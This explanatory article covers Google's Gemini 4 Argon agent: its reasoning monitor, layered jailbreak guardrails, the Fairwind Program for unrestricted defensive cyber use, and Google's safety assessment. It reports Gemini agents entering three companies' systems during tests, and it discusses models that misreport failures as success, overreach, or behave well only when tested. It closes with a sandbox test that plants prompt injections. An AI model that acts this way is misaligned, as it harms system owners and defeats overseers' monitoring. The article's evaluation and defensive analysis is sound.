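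Honest reporting is especially useful after an agent has worked overnight, because the programmer starts the morning with the agent's own account of the work. If the agent reports that it could not convert 212 orders, the programmer knows what to fix. The shop may not discover those unconverted orders for months if the agent says only that it has finished.

The monitor that follows Argon's reasoning also checks its actions and can stop a job to prevent a violation, Zorz and Colantuoni report. Few people could do this by hand, because Argon writes so much. In Artificial Analysis's tests at launch, it wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. By Google's rule of thumb, that is about 37,000 to 50,000 English words.

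Colantuoni gives no figures for how many violations the monitor misses or how often it stops harmless work, and both matter in a long job. If a monitor stopped one harmless step in 1,000, it would interrupt 18% of 200-step jobs. Reading the model's reasoning helps only when that reasoning reflects what the model is about to do.

### Cyber guardrails and the Fairwind Program

A user can also misuse Argon deliberately. An agent needs much the same skills to repair a security flaw as to exploit one, so Google restricts what the public version will do. In Google's internal tests, according to Colantuoni, Argon refused requests to write attack code or help make biological weapons. It also blocked dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material more often than earlier models did.

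Some users try to talk a model out of such refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. Google has three layers of protection against this:

- One layer examines the request together with the rest of the conversation.
- Another uses internal components to detect harmful requests that look innocent.
- A third follows the model's reasoning and ends the conversation if it becomes dangerous.

These guardrails can hinder legitimate work. A hospital's security team may need to show that a flaw is real before the software's supplier will fix it, and the public version of Argon may refuse to help.

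Google's Fairwind Program lets vetted defenders use Argon without its cyber guardrails. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026) reports that the program started on 2 September with more than 650 partners. At first it offered the specialised model Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Google's own teams also use Argon without the cyber guardrails.

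Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies as examples of high-priority defenders. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* adds Google Cloud customers and cybersecurity firms. Only some partners get the special cyber models, so not all 650 have an unrestricted Argon. On 13 October, Google announced that it was adding hundreds more partners, and security teams can still apply.

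The early results are promising, though they come from Google and from Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. Wiz scans important public systems free of charge. According to Zorz, Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. By mid-October, Wiz had also used Argon to help find a weakness that put sensitive government data at risk.

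Giving defenders a head start is sensible if attackers will soon have models of similar strength. But each new partner is another place from which someone could steal access, and the program now has many. An unrestricted agent is also a greater risk when it works alone, because it has fewer built-in refusals to stop it from attacking the wrong system.

### Gemini agents in three companies' systems

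That kind of accident has already happened with a Gemini model. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported that there were three such companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

It is unclear which Gemini model did this. Google announced Argon on 30 September, but 凤凰网 reports that Google had already put it on LMArena, a public site for comparing models, on 15 September under the name "3.8 Flash". The incident's date therefore doesn't rule Argon out. The incident is better evidence about the risks of testing Gemini agents than about Argon.

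Someone who wants an agent to test the shop's defences overnight can tell it to attack only the test copy of the website, but this relies on the agent understanding and obeying the instruction. A network rule that allows connections only to the test copy works even if the agent misreads the instruction, and a sandbox like Antigravity's adds further protection.

### Google's safety assessment and outside testers

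Google assesses its most capable models under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google tests whether a model is reaching those levels and prepares safeguards for them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to four kinds of risk. Three are misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which includes agents that act against their users' wishes. Google also assessed Argon for cheating and for overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised.

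A model that could do all the work of AI research might speed up the development of its own successors. Google found that Argon does not significantly accelerate this research from start to finish, although it is automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This is reassuring about the most extreme form of unattended work, but Google was assessing its own model.

Google also examined whether Argon can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. This matters for every other result in the assessment, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safe in the laboratory but could still misbehave when running unattended on a customer's server.

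Newsroom America reports that outside testers who tried to get past Argon's biological safeguards obtained help with less than 1% of the sub-tasks they tested. This is a strong result on misuse, but it doesn't show whether Argon would cause accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong folder, while working unattended overnight.

The report also has separate sections on independent testing for cyberattacks and manipulation, but not for loss-of-control capabilities, though outside testers may have covered that subject elsewhere. There seems to be no published independent test of how Argon behaves over many hours without supervision. A company can run its own inexpensive test by giving the agent 20 previously completed jobs in a sandbox, hiding a few harmless prompt injections in the files, and counting how often the agent follows them, cheats, or reports a failure as a success.
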